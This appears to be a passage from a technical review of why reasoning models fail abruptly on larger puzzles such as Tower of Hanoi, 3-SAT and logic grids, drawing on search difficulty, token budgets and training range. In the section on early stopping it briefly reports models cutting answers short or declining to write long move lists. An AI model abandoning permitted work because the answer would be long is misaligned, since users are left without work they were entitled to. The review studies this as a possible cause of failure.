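Because this comparison matches steps by position, it can't show whether later steps fail more often. In a separate count, 38% of the impermissible steps came in the last third of the text, only slightly more than an even spread would put there. The study also doesn't report how these mistakes change with puzzle size, so it doesn't link them to a collapse threshold. All of its results come from one family of models, and the program that sorts the steps would need retuning for another.

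### What would show cause

Only the attention measurements come from inside a model. Song and Cai compared the simulator's state with the agent's written record, and Li and colleagues rebuilt the state from the chain of thought. A written record may not match the state the network uses. A model might write down the wrong position and still act on the right one, or the reverse, as with the orange block.

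To test whether errors in a model's written record of the problem's state cause later errors, editing the record gives better evidence than only observing it. The running-total experiment in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* did edit the record, and showed that written errors cause later ones in models answering without a chain of thought, but not in Qwen3 models with thinking switched on.

The equivalent test for a performance cliff would give a reasoning model a puzzle just past its collapse threshold, such as one with nine disks, and replace the model's written position with the true one after every move. If the threshold rose by several disks, errors in the written position would be a cause of the collapse. An equally useful test would do the opposite, putting one disk on the wrong peg in the written position of a puzzle the model normally solves, to see whether the model detects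 the error.

To test the attention account, researchers would have to find the heads that look up a disk's latest move, redirect them to the right token when they miss it, and check whether the next move is then correct. If the model still chose a wrong move even though the position was correct in both the text and the network, the fault would lie in how it chooses moves.

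## Problems that become harder to search

A long solution can be easier to find than a short one. Tower of Hanoi with ten disks takes 1,023 moves, but a simple rule determines each one, so a solver that follows it never has to undo a move. In a difficult Sudoku, a solver may have to backtrack, erasing a digit that has led to a contradiction. The answer to a logic problem with 50 true-or-false variables is only 50 values long, but there are about $10^{15}$ possible combinations.

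If search causes performance cliffs, models should fail where search programs also need much more computation, even when the problem's text doesn't get longer. Researchers usually test this with 3-SAT problems.

### Conditions with three alternatives

A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions, called clauses, that each offer three alternatives. At least one alternative in every condition must hold. Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, turned such problems into menus, where the model chooses which dishes to order so that every guest is content. A small example has three dishes and five guests:

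| Guest | Content if at least one of these is true |
|---|---|
| Ana | no soup, salad, pie |
| Ben | no soup, salad, no pie |
| Cleo | no soup, no salad, pie |
| Dev | no soup, no salad, no pie |
| Eva | soup, salad, pie |

Suppose a solver starts by ordering the soup. If it also orders the salad, Cleo needs the pie and Dev needs it left out. If it leaves out the salad, Ana needs the pie and Ben needs it left out. Both choices fail, so the solver has to go back and cancel the soup. That satisfies the first four guests, and ordering the salad satisfies Eva.

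A condition fails only when all three of its alternatives fail, so it rules out one in eight combinations of values. A random problem with $n$ variables and $m$ conditions therefore has an average of $2^n (7/8)^m$ solutions, according to *BeyondBench* (2025).

| Conditions per variable | Average solutions, 10 variables | Average solutions, 50 variables |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71 | 1.8 billion |
| 4.27 | 3.4 | 470 |
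| 6 | 0.3 | 0.005 |

With few conditions per variable, solutions are plentiful and almost any series of choices leads to one. With many, contradictions appear after a few choices, and a solver can soon show that no solution exists. In between, a solver may discover a wrong early choice only many steps later. For large random problems, the change comes at about 4.27 conditions per variable, where roughly half the problems have a solution. (The average there is still well above one because the solvable problems have many solutions each.)

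Problems near this ratio are the hardest for known search programs. In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) ran one such program, MiniSat, on problems with 75 variables, and the number of choices it made peaked near this ratio. So if an experimenter fixes the number of variables and keeps adding conditions, the text keeps getting longer, but the search gets harder and then easier.

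### DeepSeek-R1 and the hard range

Hazra and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 on problems of up to 10 variables and 110 conditions. All five did worst near the critical ratio and better on either side. In the hard range, accuracy on finding a solution dropped to about 10%, but R1 did better there than the other four did in the easy ranges.

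A model that guesses would also do better at both ends than in the middle, so a dip in the middle doesn't prove that a model is searching. Most reasonable choices work when there are few conditions, and "no solution" is nearly always right when there are many. With 10 variables and 110 conditions, fewer than one random problem in 2,000 has a solution. Hazra and colleagues suspect that models partly rely on this pattern, treating a long list of conditions as a sign that no solution exists.

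The better evidence comes from problems that have solutions. The other models did better when a larger share of all combinations were solutions, as they would if they were guessing, but R1's accuracy did not depend on that share. R1 was also nearly perfect on 2-SAT, in which each condition has two alternatives, while the other models were less accurate near its critical ratio of one condition per variable.

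R1 searched in its written reasoning. It tried a value, worked out what followed, and backtracked when it met a contradiction, whereas GPT-4o made one choice after another without backtracking. R1's mistakes came partly from losing track of its search. In one attempt, it treated a variable as still set when it had just undone that choice. In another, it checked only 47 of 48 conditions. It also often stopped before trying every branch. Search can therefore cause failures indirectly, because it adds steps and requires the model to restore an earlier state each time it backtracks.

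R1 could use up to 32,000 tokens for its chain of thought, while the other models had between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens in total. When Hazra and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo only to translate the menu into formal conditions and gave those to the solver MiniSat, accuracy approached 100% at every ratio. So understanding the conditions was not the obstacle, at least for that model.

Hazra and colleagues conclude that search difficulty explains the decline better than problem size does. Their test is too small to establish this, because 10 variables allow only 1,024 combinations, few enough for a solver to check them all.

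### Larger problems and GPT-5

Zhang, Chen and Chen gave 75-variable problems to 12 models, including GPT-5 and o1. Accuracy did not recover beyond the hard range. At five or more conditions per variable, where almost no problem has a solution, most models kept answering "satisfiable" and scored close to zero. GPT-5 and o1 did much better. GPT-5 answered "satisfiable" less often as the number of conditions rose, but the change was later and more gradual than it should have been.

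Problems beyond the critical ratio are easy only for a solver that looks for contradictions. The prompt may also have made the task harder for the models without a hidden chain of thought, because it told them to solve the problem step by step but output only the results.

To keep a default answer from earning credit, the team paired each unsolvable problem with a solvable one that differed by a single change, and a model had to judge both correctly. Always answering "satisfiable" therefore scores zero, and random guessing scores 25%. GPT-5 got 79% of pairs right with 25 variables and 35% with 50. The second figure is less reliable because only about a fifth of the runs at that size finished before timing out. The timeouts fit the search explanation, since the amount of searching can multiply as variables are added.

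GPT-5 still did well on 2-SAT problems with 50 variables. A program can solve any 2-SAT problem quickly, because ruling out one alternative in a condition forces the other, and the solver only has to follow these implications. The contrast with 3-SAT is the clearest sign that search makes a difference for a newer model, though the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. The 50-variable 3-SAT problems had 175 to 200 conditions, and the 2-SAT problems were probably much shorter, since random ones usually have no solution beyond about one condition per variable.

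### Logic grids

In a logic-grid puzzle, the solver works out from clues who lives in which house and what they drink, own or do. *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,000 generated puzzles, with two to six houses and two to six attributes per house. The values of one attribute can be assigned to $N$ houses in $N!$ ways, so $M$ attributes allow $(N!)^M$ arrangements. There are 216 arrangements for three houses and three attributes, and about $10^{17}$ for six of each.

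This number can overstate the difficulty. Lin and colleagues print an example with 216 arrangements in which the cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker, so the milk drinker can't be in the first house. Another clue rules out the second house, which leaves the third, and the remaining clues fill in the rest of the grid without any guessing. The team also measured difficulty by running a solver called Z3 on each puzzle and counting its conflicts, the times it reached a contradiction and had to backtrack.

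Most models struggled with puzzles that had more than $10^7$ arrangements or caused more than 20 conflicts. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved, meaning every cell of the grid was correct.

| Model | Under $10^3$ arrangements | $10^3$ to $10^6$ | $10^6$ to $10^{10}$ | $10^{10}$ or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 97 | 92 | 78 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98 | 96 | 74 | 29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85 | 29 | 4 | 1 |
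| GPT-4o | 80 | 20 | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 81 | 23 | 2 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 39 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two reasoning models kept solving puzzles at much higher difficulty than the other models, although o1's scores are slightly inflated because Lin and colleagues took the best of three runs. Making a non-reasoning model larger helped only on the smaller puzzles. The Llama model with 405 billion parameters solved twice as many of the smallest puzzles as the one with 8 billion, but both failed nearly all the puzzles with a million or more possible arrangements.

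More attempts helped GPT-4o if someone could pick out the right answer. When it had 128 tries per puzzle and a puzzle counted as solved if any try was correct, its score rose from 2.5% to 49% in the third group and from 0.5% to 7% in the last. If every puzzle in the third group had been equally hard, with a 2.5% chance of success per try, GPT-4o would have solved about 96% of them. It failed all 128 tries on about half, so difficulty varied widely within the group. Using the most common answer raised the score only to 7.5%, and asking GPT-4o to check its own work raised its overall score from 31.7% to 33%.

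The hidden reasoning of o1-preview, an earlier version of o1, also grew longer as puzzles required more search. The model used about 400 tokens per Z3 conflict on puzzles with fewer than 20 conflicts, but its token use levelled off above 30 conflicts.

These results fit the search explanation but don't rule out others. A larger grid also has more cells to fill and usually more clues to remember, and one wrong cell fails the puzzle. A better test would compare grids of the same size that cause different numbers of conflicts. The four groups are also too wide for the table to show whether accuracy falls abruptly within any of them.

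In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), the strongest models did well on graph colouring, in which connected nodes must get different colours, but every model outside the top eight scored below 50%. Utsho and colleagues point out that graphs are hardest to colour when there are barely enough colours. But their paper doesn't give the settings for each difficulty level, so readers again can't match its colouring or satisfiability results to a solver's effort.

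### Steep falls with nothing to search

Models also fail on problems that need no backtracking. Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, tested seven open models on several kinds of 2-SAT. In one kind, the solver can freely choose the values of some variables, and each remaining variable must then have the same value as one of these or the opposite value. The table shows how often two of the strongest models gave a valid solution.

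| Conditions | GPT-OSS-120B (%) | Qwen3-Next-80B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83 | 92 |
| 15 | 47 | 53 |
| 20 | 50 | 63 |
| 50 | 8 | 8 |

Both models still correctly said that a solution existed at least 98% of the time, which is easy because every problem of this kind has one. Each figure comes from 10 problems in six wordings, so the small rise between 15 and 20 conditions is probably noise, but the fall from 10 to 50 is far too large to be. A problem with 50 conditions links only 25 variables to the free ones, and a 2-SAT program would solve it almost instantly.

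Wording also affects accuracy, even though it doesn't change the search. When Es-sebbani and colleagues used a language model to rewrite the conditions as short detective, spy or heist stories, accuracy was about 25 points lower than when the conditions followed fixed sentence patterns.

Tests on graph problems give similar evidence. Zhang and colleagues included three problems, such as minimum spanning tree, that a solver can solve by following a fixed rule, without undoing any choice. Scored by its most common answer, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B got 39% of these right on graphs of 31–50 nodes and 4% on graphs of 121–160. On three problems that involve exploring a graph step by step, its score fell from 50% to 10%.

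Harder search is a good explanation for failures near the critical ratio in 3-SAT and for at least part of the decline on large logic grids. It may also explain why River Crossing is so difficult when the boat is barely large enough, since few plans work. It can't explain why accuracy falls on the chain graphs of Rameshkumar and colleagues, which have only one path, or on the task of reversing a list. It also doesn't fit the failures on Tower of Hanoi when the prompt supplied the algorithm.

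## Stopping early and running out of tokens

Answers that end too soon could also produce a performance cliff. The cause is the test's token budget if the full solution doesn't fit within it, or the model itself if it stops with plenty of tokens left.

### Does the answer fit?

Lawsen estimates that writing one Tower of Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens, so a list of moves for N disks needs about $10(2^N - 1)$ tokens, plus a small overhead. The last column shows how many complete lists fit in the Apple test's 64,000-token budget.

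| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one list | Lists that fit in 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 25 |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 12 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 6 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 1 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0 |

The token budget has room for the full Tower of Hanoi solution with at most 12 disks. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy had already collapsed at nine disks, where the solution takes only about 8% of the budget.

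The budget also has to cover the chain of thought, and the prompt told the models to write out the complete list of moves for every solution they considered. With nine disks, the budget still allows about 125 tokens per move, enough to note the position of the disks each time. With 12 disks, it allows only about 16, so a model that drafts the whole solution before giving it runs out of tokens. The limit could cause failures at 12 disks, but it is a poor explanation for the failures at eight or nine.

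Lawsen first estimated a much lower limit, assuming that a model rewrites the whole list so far after every move, which makes the token count grow with the square of the number of moves. Seven disks would then need about 81,000 tokens, putting the limit almost exactly where the models began to fail. Commenters pointed out that on large puzzles the models go straight to the final list, and Lawsen corrected the estimate. R1's results also contradict the first estimate. Eight disks would have needed about 326,000 tokens, but R1 solved them in 18% of its attempts.

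*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports a similar check. Its models had 30,000 tokens for puzzles of up to eight disks, and no answer reached the limit.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first wrong move typically comes about 10% of the way through the ten-disk solution, or roughly 1,000 tokens into the list of moves. Running out of tokens would cut off the end of the answer, so it can't explain an illegal move that early.

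Rameshkumar and colleagues checked for truncation in their graph problems using the serving software's record of why each response ended, such as the model finishing or reaching the length limit. R1 and o3-mini rarely reached the limit. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o reached it across the range of lookaheads, so truncation may account for some of these non-reasoning models' failures. In rare cases, mostly with the largest graphs, the service refused a request as too long, and the team did not count these refusals as errors.

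### Stopping with room to spare

Shojaee and colleagues found that the number of thinking tokens rises with puzzle size until close to the collapse threshold and then falls, although the puzzles keep getting longer. The fall was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and most attempts ended far below the token limit. Rameshkumar and colleagues saw the same pattern on graphs, where the models wrote less as the lookahead grew.

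Lawsen argues in the corrected paper that the models know the method but stop because the answer would be long, and quotes a line from another user's replication of the Tower of Hanoi test: "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". One line from one run can't show how common this is. The refusals by Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1 in the study by Igbinedion and colleagues are better evidence. Both models were in the Apple test, so some of its zero scores on the largest puzzles may also be answers that the models cut short.

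Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and this did not help. Shorter requests should have helped if models were stopping because the full answer would be long.

Some newer models write less on harder problems, though not all do. In *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) tested models on 113 mostly unsolved mathematics problems. On failed attempts, token use fell as the problems got harder, from about 102,000 to 74,000 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79,000 to 55,000 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The researchers take this to mean that the models abandon approaches sooner. Experts rated difficulty by judging how far each problem was from a solution, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of problem size.

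*OckBench* (2025), which measures how efficiently models use their tokens, reports the opposite trend. Across nine settings of OpenAI's reasoning models, token use generally rose as the share of correct answers fell, and some attempts at problems the models almost never solved were very long. Similarly, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 116,200 tokens and got 21.5% right, while a much larger model from the same family averaged 26,200 and got 67.5%.

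### Three patterns of effort

*ReEfBench* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tracked how long the reasoning was and how far it got. Each problem gives a model a set of facts and rules and asks whether a conclusion is true. For example, "Rex is a dog" and "all dogs are vertebrates" imply "Rex is a vertebrate". Difficulty is the number of layers of inference between the facts and the conclusion, which ranges from 3 to 11, with 100 problems at each level.

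A language model split each chain of thought into separate statements, and a program checked them and found the deepest correct one. A model that reaches layer 11 has worked its way to the conclusion. Among the 25 models, Fu and colleagues describe three patterns as problems get deeper:

- **Adaptive scaling:** the model writes more and reasons more deeply.
- **Saturation or collapse:** the model's token use levels off or falls, and so does the depth it reaches.
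- **Diluted expansion:** the model writes more without reasoning more deeply.

The table shows token use and depth at level 11, and the percentage of correct answers at four levels.

| Model | Tokens | Average depth reached | Level 5 | Level 7 | Level 9 | Level 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, thinking on | 3,500 | 10.3 | 100 | 97 | 98 | 63 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 16,800 | 10.5 | 100 | 94 | 82 | 51 |
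| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 3,400 | 10.0 | 98 | 99 | 82 | 30 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking on | 4,100 | 8.5 | 97 | 90 | 39 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 6,000 | 4.8 | 32 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking on | 1,700 | 4.4 | 77 | 22 | 0 | 0 |

The first two models show adaptive scaling. Their accuracy still falls, and Opus 4.5 loses 35 points between levels 9 and 11. Reduced effort can't be the cause, since both models were still writing more. Qwen3-235B-Thinking may have run out of tokens, because the test capped reasoning models at 24,000 and its average of 16,800 suggests that some attempts reached the cap.

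The distilled 7B model shows saturation, and Qwen3-4B shows collapse. Qwen3-4B wrote about 1,700 tokens at level 11, compared with an average of 2,700 across all levels. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking off shows diluted expansion. Its accuracy fell from 99% at level 5 to 33% at level 11.

Scores near zero are far below what guessing between true and false would give. The program builds each problem backwards from its conclusion, so the conclusion always follows from the facts. A model that fails to find the proof and answers that the conclusion doesn't hold would be wrong every time.

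Fu and colleagues suspect that training can cause early saturation. The original Qwen3-235B was trained on both long and short chains of thought, and its token use stopped growing much earlier than that of Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a later version specialised for long ones. But the later version may differ in other ways that affect the comparison. Qwen3-235B-Instruct, the matching version specialised for short answers, also beat the original at level 9, by 82% to 39%, with fewer tokens on average, so longer thinking can't explain all of the later versions' gain.

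### Making models think longer

If stopping early causes the failures, making a model continue should restore its accuracy. One way to do this is budget forcing, which blocks the marker that ends the chain of thought until the model has written a set number of tokens. In *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), budget forcing left the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model about the same and sometimes lowered that of the 70-billion-parameter one.

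*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) compares forced long reasoning with long reasoning that R1-32B, a smaller version of R1, produced by itself. As reasoning length rose from 6,000–8,000 tokens to 12,000–16,000 tokens, accuracy fell almost the same way in both cases, from 54.2% to 47.3% without forcing and from 53.8% to 48.2% with it. The unforced decline could be because harder problems lead to longer reasoning. The hardest mathematics problems benefited from more thinking, but only up to about 7,500 tokens.

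How much extra length helps depends on whether the model can solve the problem at all. In *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), accuracy on the hardest questions stayed low whether the reasoning was short or long. Length mattered most on questions the model solved some of the time. On those questions, accuracy was highest when a response was about as long as the model's correct answers to the same question, or slightly shorter, and lower when it was much shorter or longer. Extra thinking should therefore help most in the middle of a cliff, where the model still solves some problems, and least beyond it.

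*The Deterministic Horizon* tests whether longer thinking helps once accuracy has dropped. On list-reordering problems that needed more than 20 swaps, a prompt encouraging longer reasoning raised the accuracy of 12 models by only 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points. Telling the models how many swaps the shortest solution needed raised it by 3.6 to 6.9 points. R1's accuracy rose from 39.7% to 40.4% with encouragement and to 45.9% with the number of swaps.

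In a sample of failed attempts from that study, 21% ended prematurely. If the same share of R1's failed attempts on these problems ended prematurely, and all of those had succeeded instead, its accuracy would have risen from about 40% to about 52%. Early stopping is therefore a minor cause of failure on this task. The study ran its reasoning models at medium effort, and according to the study, their thresholds could be higher at higher effort.

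Higher effort settings give mixed results on 2026 models. *CaveBench* (2026) asks models to work out how a physical apparatus behaves from images. On the same 200 six-step questions, raising effort from low to high increased the score of the model it calls Sol from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered Gemini's from 15.5% to 8.0%. Sol's score rose from 40% to 100% on driven pendulums and fell from 70% to 50% on a test of stress patterns, though with only ten questions each, the fall could be chance. The test did not vary the number of steps, so it can't show whether higher effort moves a collapse threshold. In Tran and Saparov's citation searches, high effort reliably helped only one of three models.

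None of these experiments brought accuracy beyond a threshold back to its level on easier problems.

### Cause or consequence

Too little thinking can cause failure. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on simple problems such as deciding which of two symbols is more common in a list. With reasoning off, accuracy quickly dropped to chance as the lists got longer. With reasoning on, at any effort setting, accuracy was nearly perfect and thinking tokens grew in proportion to list length. A model that stopped using more tokens as the lists got longer would fail at such a task. But Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on lists of 101 items, and its accuracy still dropped to about 75% on the longer lists.

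The decline in average thinking tokens near a threshold doesn't show that stopping early causes the failures there. Suppose successful attempts take 12,000 tokens and failed ones 6,000, whatever the puzzle size. If the success rate falls from 90% to 10%, average use falls from 11,400 tokens to 6,600, even though neither kind of attempt has become shorter. This would happen whether short attempts fail because they are short or end early because they have gone wrong.

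Evidence from the graph problems suggests that mistakes shorten the work. When R1 wrongly answered that no path existed, it had usually skipped a needed edge and then searched what was left. An edge missed at step 20 of a 300-step path removes the other 280 steps from the search, so the model finishes sooner. If R1 missed edges at a constant rate, token use would level off on long paths. For token use to fall, the misses would have to come earlier on longer paths, which fits an error rate that rises with length.

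A model can also fail despite plenty of thinking. *BeyondBench* describes a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi attempt in which Qwen3-4B-Thinking made 89 of the 127 moves correctly. It then lost track of the disks, used about 500 tokens trying to reconstruct their positions and went on to make illegal moves.

Stopping is most clearly the cause of failure when a model declines to write the list at all. Even then, the model might have failed if it had tried, because models that did attempt the larger puzzles typically went wrong early.

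## The range of problems seen in training

A model with plenty of room to write out its reasoning can still fail if the problem is larger than any it trained on. On this account, a model learns to solve a puzzle in the sizes and forms that its training covers, plus perhaps slightly larger ones, and its accuracy drops abruptly beyond that range. Researchers call success on problems longer than the training examples length generalisation, and the claim is that language models have little of it.

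### What the explanation predicts

If the range of problems seen in training explains these failures, the difficulty at which a model's accuracy collapses should depend more on how common the puzzle is in the training data than on how many moves it takes. That threshold should rise when developers add harder cases to the training. Changing a puzzle's labels or wording should also lower accuracy, even if the steps stay the same, because the puzzle no longer resembles the version the model practised.

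Training on harder problems would raise the difficulty at which models fail under other explanations too, because practice lowers the error rate. Accuracy that starts to fall near the largest problem size seen in training, whatever that size is, would point more specifically to the training range as the cause.

It also matters which part of a problem is unfamiliar. Every move in a nine-disk Tower of Hanoi has a counterpart in smaller puzzles, so only the length of the sequence can be new.

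### Matching parts of a solution

The idea predates reasoning models. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic grids and a dynamic programming problem, which is solved by combining the answers to smaller versions of the same problem. The task was to choose entries from a list so that their sum was as large as possible and no two were next to each other. GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right.

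The team then trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplications and 142,000 list problems with up to five entries. It became nearly perfect on new problems within the trained sizes, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. Training on fully worked solutions produced the same pattern. The team also kept training on multiplication long after the model had mastered the trained sizes, spending $50,000 on one run, but its accuracy on larger problems did not improve.

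Dziri and colleagues explain this by suggesting that models match parts of a problem to parts they saw in training. To multiply 7 by 49, a solver works out 7 × 9 = 63, writes the 3 and carries the 6, then works out 7 × 4 = 28 and adds the 6 to get 34, which makes 343. A model that has often seen the first step, for example in 7 × 19 and 7 × 89, can reproduce it without calculating. Small problems consist largely of parts like this, but large ones require long chains of calculations that never appeared in training.

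To test this, they took each intermediate result in a test problem, together with all the calculations leading up to it, and counted how often the same piece occurred in the training data. Pieces from problems the model solved occurred much more often. This is only a correlation, and problems with many common pieces may simply be easier. Another sign of recall came from a version of the training that left out four-digit by two-digit multiplications. In 82.3% of the correct answers to those problems, the working contained at least one mistake.

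Their second argument does not involve training data at all. Suppose a model gets each step wrong with probability $\epsilon$, and returns to the right value by luck with probability at most $c$. If $s_n$ is the chance of being right after $n$ steps, then

$$s_n \le (1-\epsilon-c)\,s_{n-1} + c,$$

and the bound falls towards $c/(c+\epsilon)$. With a 1% error rate and a 0.1% chance of lucky recovery, that is about 9%. A model would decline this way even if its training had covered every size, so the argument supports multiplying errors, and only the drop just outside the trained sizes supports matching.

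Reasoning models have since weakened the general conclusion that transformers can't combine many steps. Some can often add numbers with hundreds of digits, for example. Raju and Netrapalli point out that a transformer can provably compute more with a written chain of thought than without one. But Dziri and colleagues also used solutions written out step by step, so the way newer models learn to use their written steps probably matters too.

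### Common puzzles and rare ones

Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. This would explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers to them stayed valid only until about move 4, though it solved much longer Tower of Hanoi puzzles. They argue that search can't be the reason, because there are far fewer possible 11-move sequences for River Crossing with three pairs than 255-move sequences for Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. That comparison is weak, since a solver that knows the rule for Tower of Hanoi doesn't have to search those sequences.

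Their suggestion about the web is also a guess, because they did not count examples. Three pairs in a two-person boat is the usual textbook size of this puzzle, which is better known with jealous husbands and their wives. If unfamiliarity caused the failure, the unfamiliar part was more likely the wording about actors and agents than the size.

An experimenter who trains a model from scratch knows exactly which problem sizes it was trained on. In *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026), Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues trained small models on sizes 1 to 7 of the four Apple puzzles and tested them on sizes 8 to 10. Each model received the current position and the goal, predicted the next position, and continued from its own prediction. The table shows the best model for each puzzle.

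| Puzzle | New problems, sizes 1–7 (%) | Sizes 8–10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks World | 97 | 81 |
| Tower of Hanoi | 11 | 0 |
| Checker Jumping | 1 | 0.1 |
| River Crossing | 0 | 0 |

The training-range explanation fits none of these rows well. In Blocks World, the model T5 scored 84% at sizes 8 and 9 and 75% at size 10, a gradual decline beyond the trained sizes. In the other puzzles, the models failed even at trained sizes. On Tower of Hanoi, T5 solved one of nine test problems, the one with a single disk. These failures are weak evidence about large reasoning models, because the set contains only 42 Tower of Hanoi problems for sizes 1 to 7 and the models wrote no chain of thought. But they do show that a model doesn't always learn to solve the sizes in its training data.

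### Search learned from scratch

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found a much clearer limit. They trained small transformers to name the next node on the path to a goal in a graph. One model trained on lookaheads of up to 12 could also handle 13 and 14, but nothing larger.

How often each lookahead appeared in training also mattered. A model trained on ordinary random graphs, where most lookaheads are one or two, had low accuracy at a lookahead of five, although its training data included some examples of that lookahead. A model trained on examples spread evenly over the possible lookaheads had nearly perfect accuracy.

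The team traced the attention inside the networks and found a search method. For each node, the network keeps a set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer merges these sets. A set can double in size with every layer, so six layers could in principle search well beyond 12 steps. But the network often merged smaller sets than it could have, because the training problems never required more. A model can therefore follow a real algorithm and still fail on problems just beyond its training range.

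More training does not always remove the limit. As the training graphs got larger, fewer of the 14 training runs learned the task. Larger networks did no better, and letting the model write out its search step by step helped but did not solve the problem.

### Extending the range by self-training

If a model can solve problems slightly harder than those it trained on, its answers can serve as training data for the next round. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) used this in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* to extend the range step by step. They trained a small transformer on additions of up to 16 digits, written with the last digit first. The model then solved 50,000 additions with 17 digits, trained on its own answers and moved on to 18. It eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, without receiving a correct answer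 for more than 16 digits. The same method extended string copying from 10 characters to more than 120.

On multiplication and mazes, the models' mistakes entered the training data and compounded from round to round. The team prevented this by discarding suspiciously short answers and keeping answers on which several models agreed. The results contradict the strictest version of the claim, since each round depends on success just outside the training range, but they support the prediction that the threshold moves with training.

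How far a model can go beyond its training depends on the task, as Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*. They analyse a one-layer transformer that learns to track a state through a series of actions and writes down each new state. Two kinds of task behave differently:

- On a clock face, exactly one turn takes the hand from any given hour to any other. After training on short sequences, the model can solve much longer ones, up to length $d^{c}$, where $d$ is the longest length in the set-up and $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1.
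- In a shell game with five cups, 24 of the 120 possible shuffles move the ball from the first cup to the third. Here the model can solve only sequences that are a constant number of times longer than those in training.

The difference comes from attention. On the clock task, the model learns to attend almost entirely to the previous state and the next action. On the shuffling task, it still gives some attention to other parts of the text, which does more harm as the sequence grows. This resembles the mechanism that Raju and Netrapalli propose, though Huang and colleagues derive it from the training process.

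They also prove that self-training can double the solvable length at every stage, so nine stages take a model from sequences of 2 steps to 1,024. Their experiments with small transformers match the theory. The proof covers only one simplified network and one type of task, but it shows that two task families with the same training lengths can have very different thresholds.

### Reinforcement learning on easy problems

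Reasoning models learn mostly by reinforcement learning, and several recent experiments train models this way on easy problems, then test them on harder ones. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used tasks such as editing a list. For example, counting positions from 0, a model starts with [1, 2, 3], inserts 4 at position 2, deletes position 0 and inserts 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on lengths of 5 to 10 and tested it on lengths of up to 30.

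When a model had learned by imitating worked solutions, its accuracy fell sharply on problems longer than those it was trained on, as GPT-3's had in 2023. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better on longer problems. But a model that had practised only single edits barely improved on sequences of mixed edits, while one that had practised sequences improved on both. Training therefore has to include combining steps as well as the steps themselves. On tasks that merge results from separate branches, accuracy declined steeply with length even for the model that had practised whole problems.

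Other studies report similar partial success. In *Countdown*, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) trained models on puzzles with three and four numbers. A 1.5-billion-parameter model then solved nearly 70% of puzzles with five numbers and about 40% with six, where a puzzle counted as solved if any of 32 attempts succeeded. This scoring is generous, because a model that solves 40% of puzzles this way may succeed in as few as 1.6% of its attempts. In *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (2026), training on Rubik's Cubes scrambled with three turns carried over to cubes scrambled with four and five.

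Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *OMEGA* that the benefit of training on easier problems depends on the kind of problem. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the two easiest levels of many types of mathematics problem. On logic grids, where it started at 30%, its accuracy rose by 61 percentage points at the trained levels and by 53 points at harder levels. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. On finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the model got 3% right at level 5 both before and after training on levels 1 to 4, so the threshold did not move.

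The reward may explain why such an edge persists. In this kind of training, a model learns only from problems it sometimes solves. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time solves a 20-step problem in 12% of attempts, but a 100-step problem only about three times in 100,000, so long problems give it almost no signal about what to change. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified transformer, which learns to combine steps up to a critical length and then meets a barrier.

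Gradually increasing the difficulty of training problems should help, and some evidence suggests that it does. In *h1* (2025), training on primary-school problems chained into longer and longer series raised accuracy on harder mathematics tests by up to 2.06 times. In *R-Horizon* (2025), training on chained problems improved results on chains longer than those used in training.

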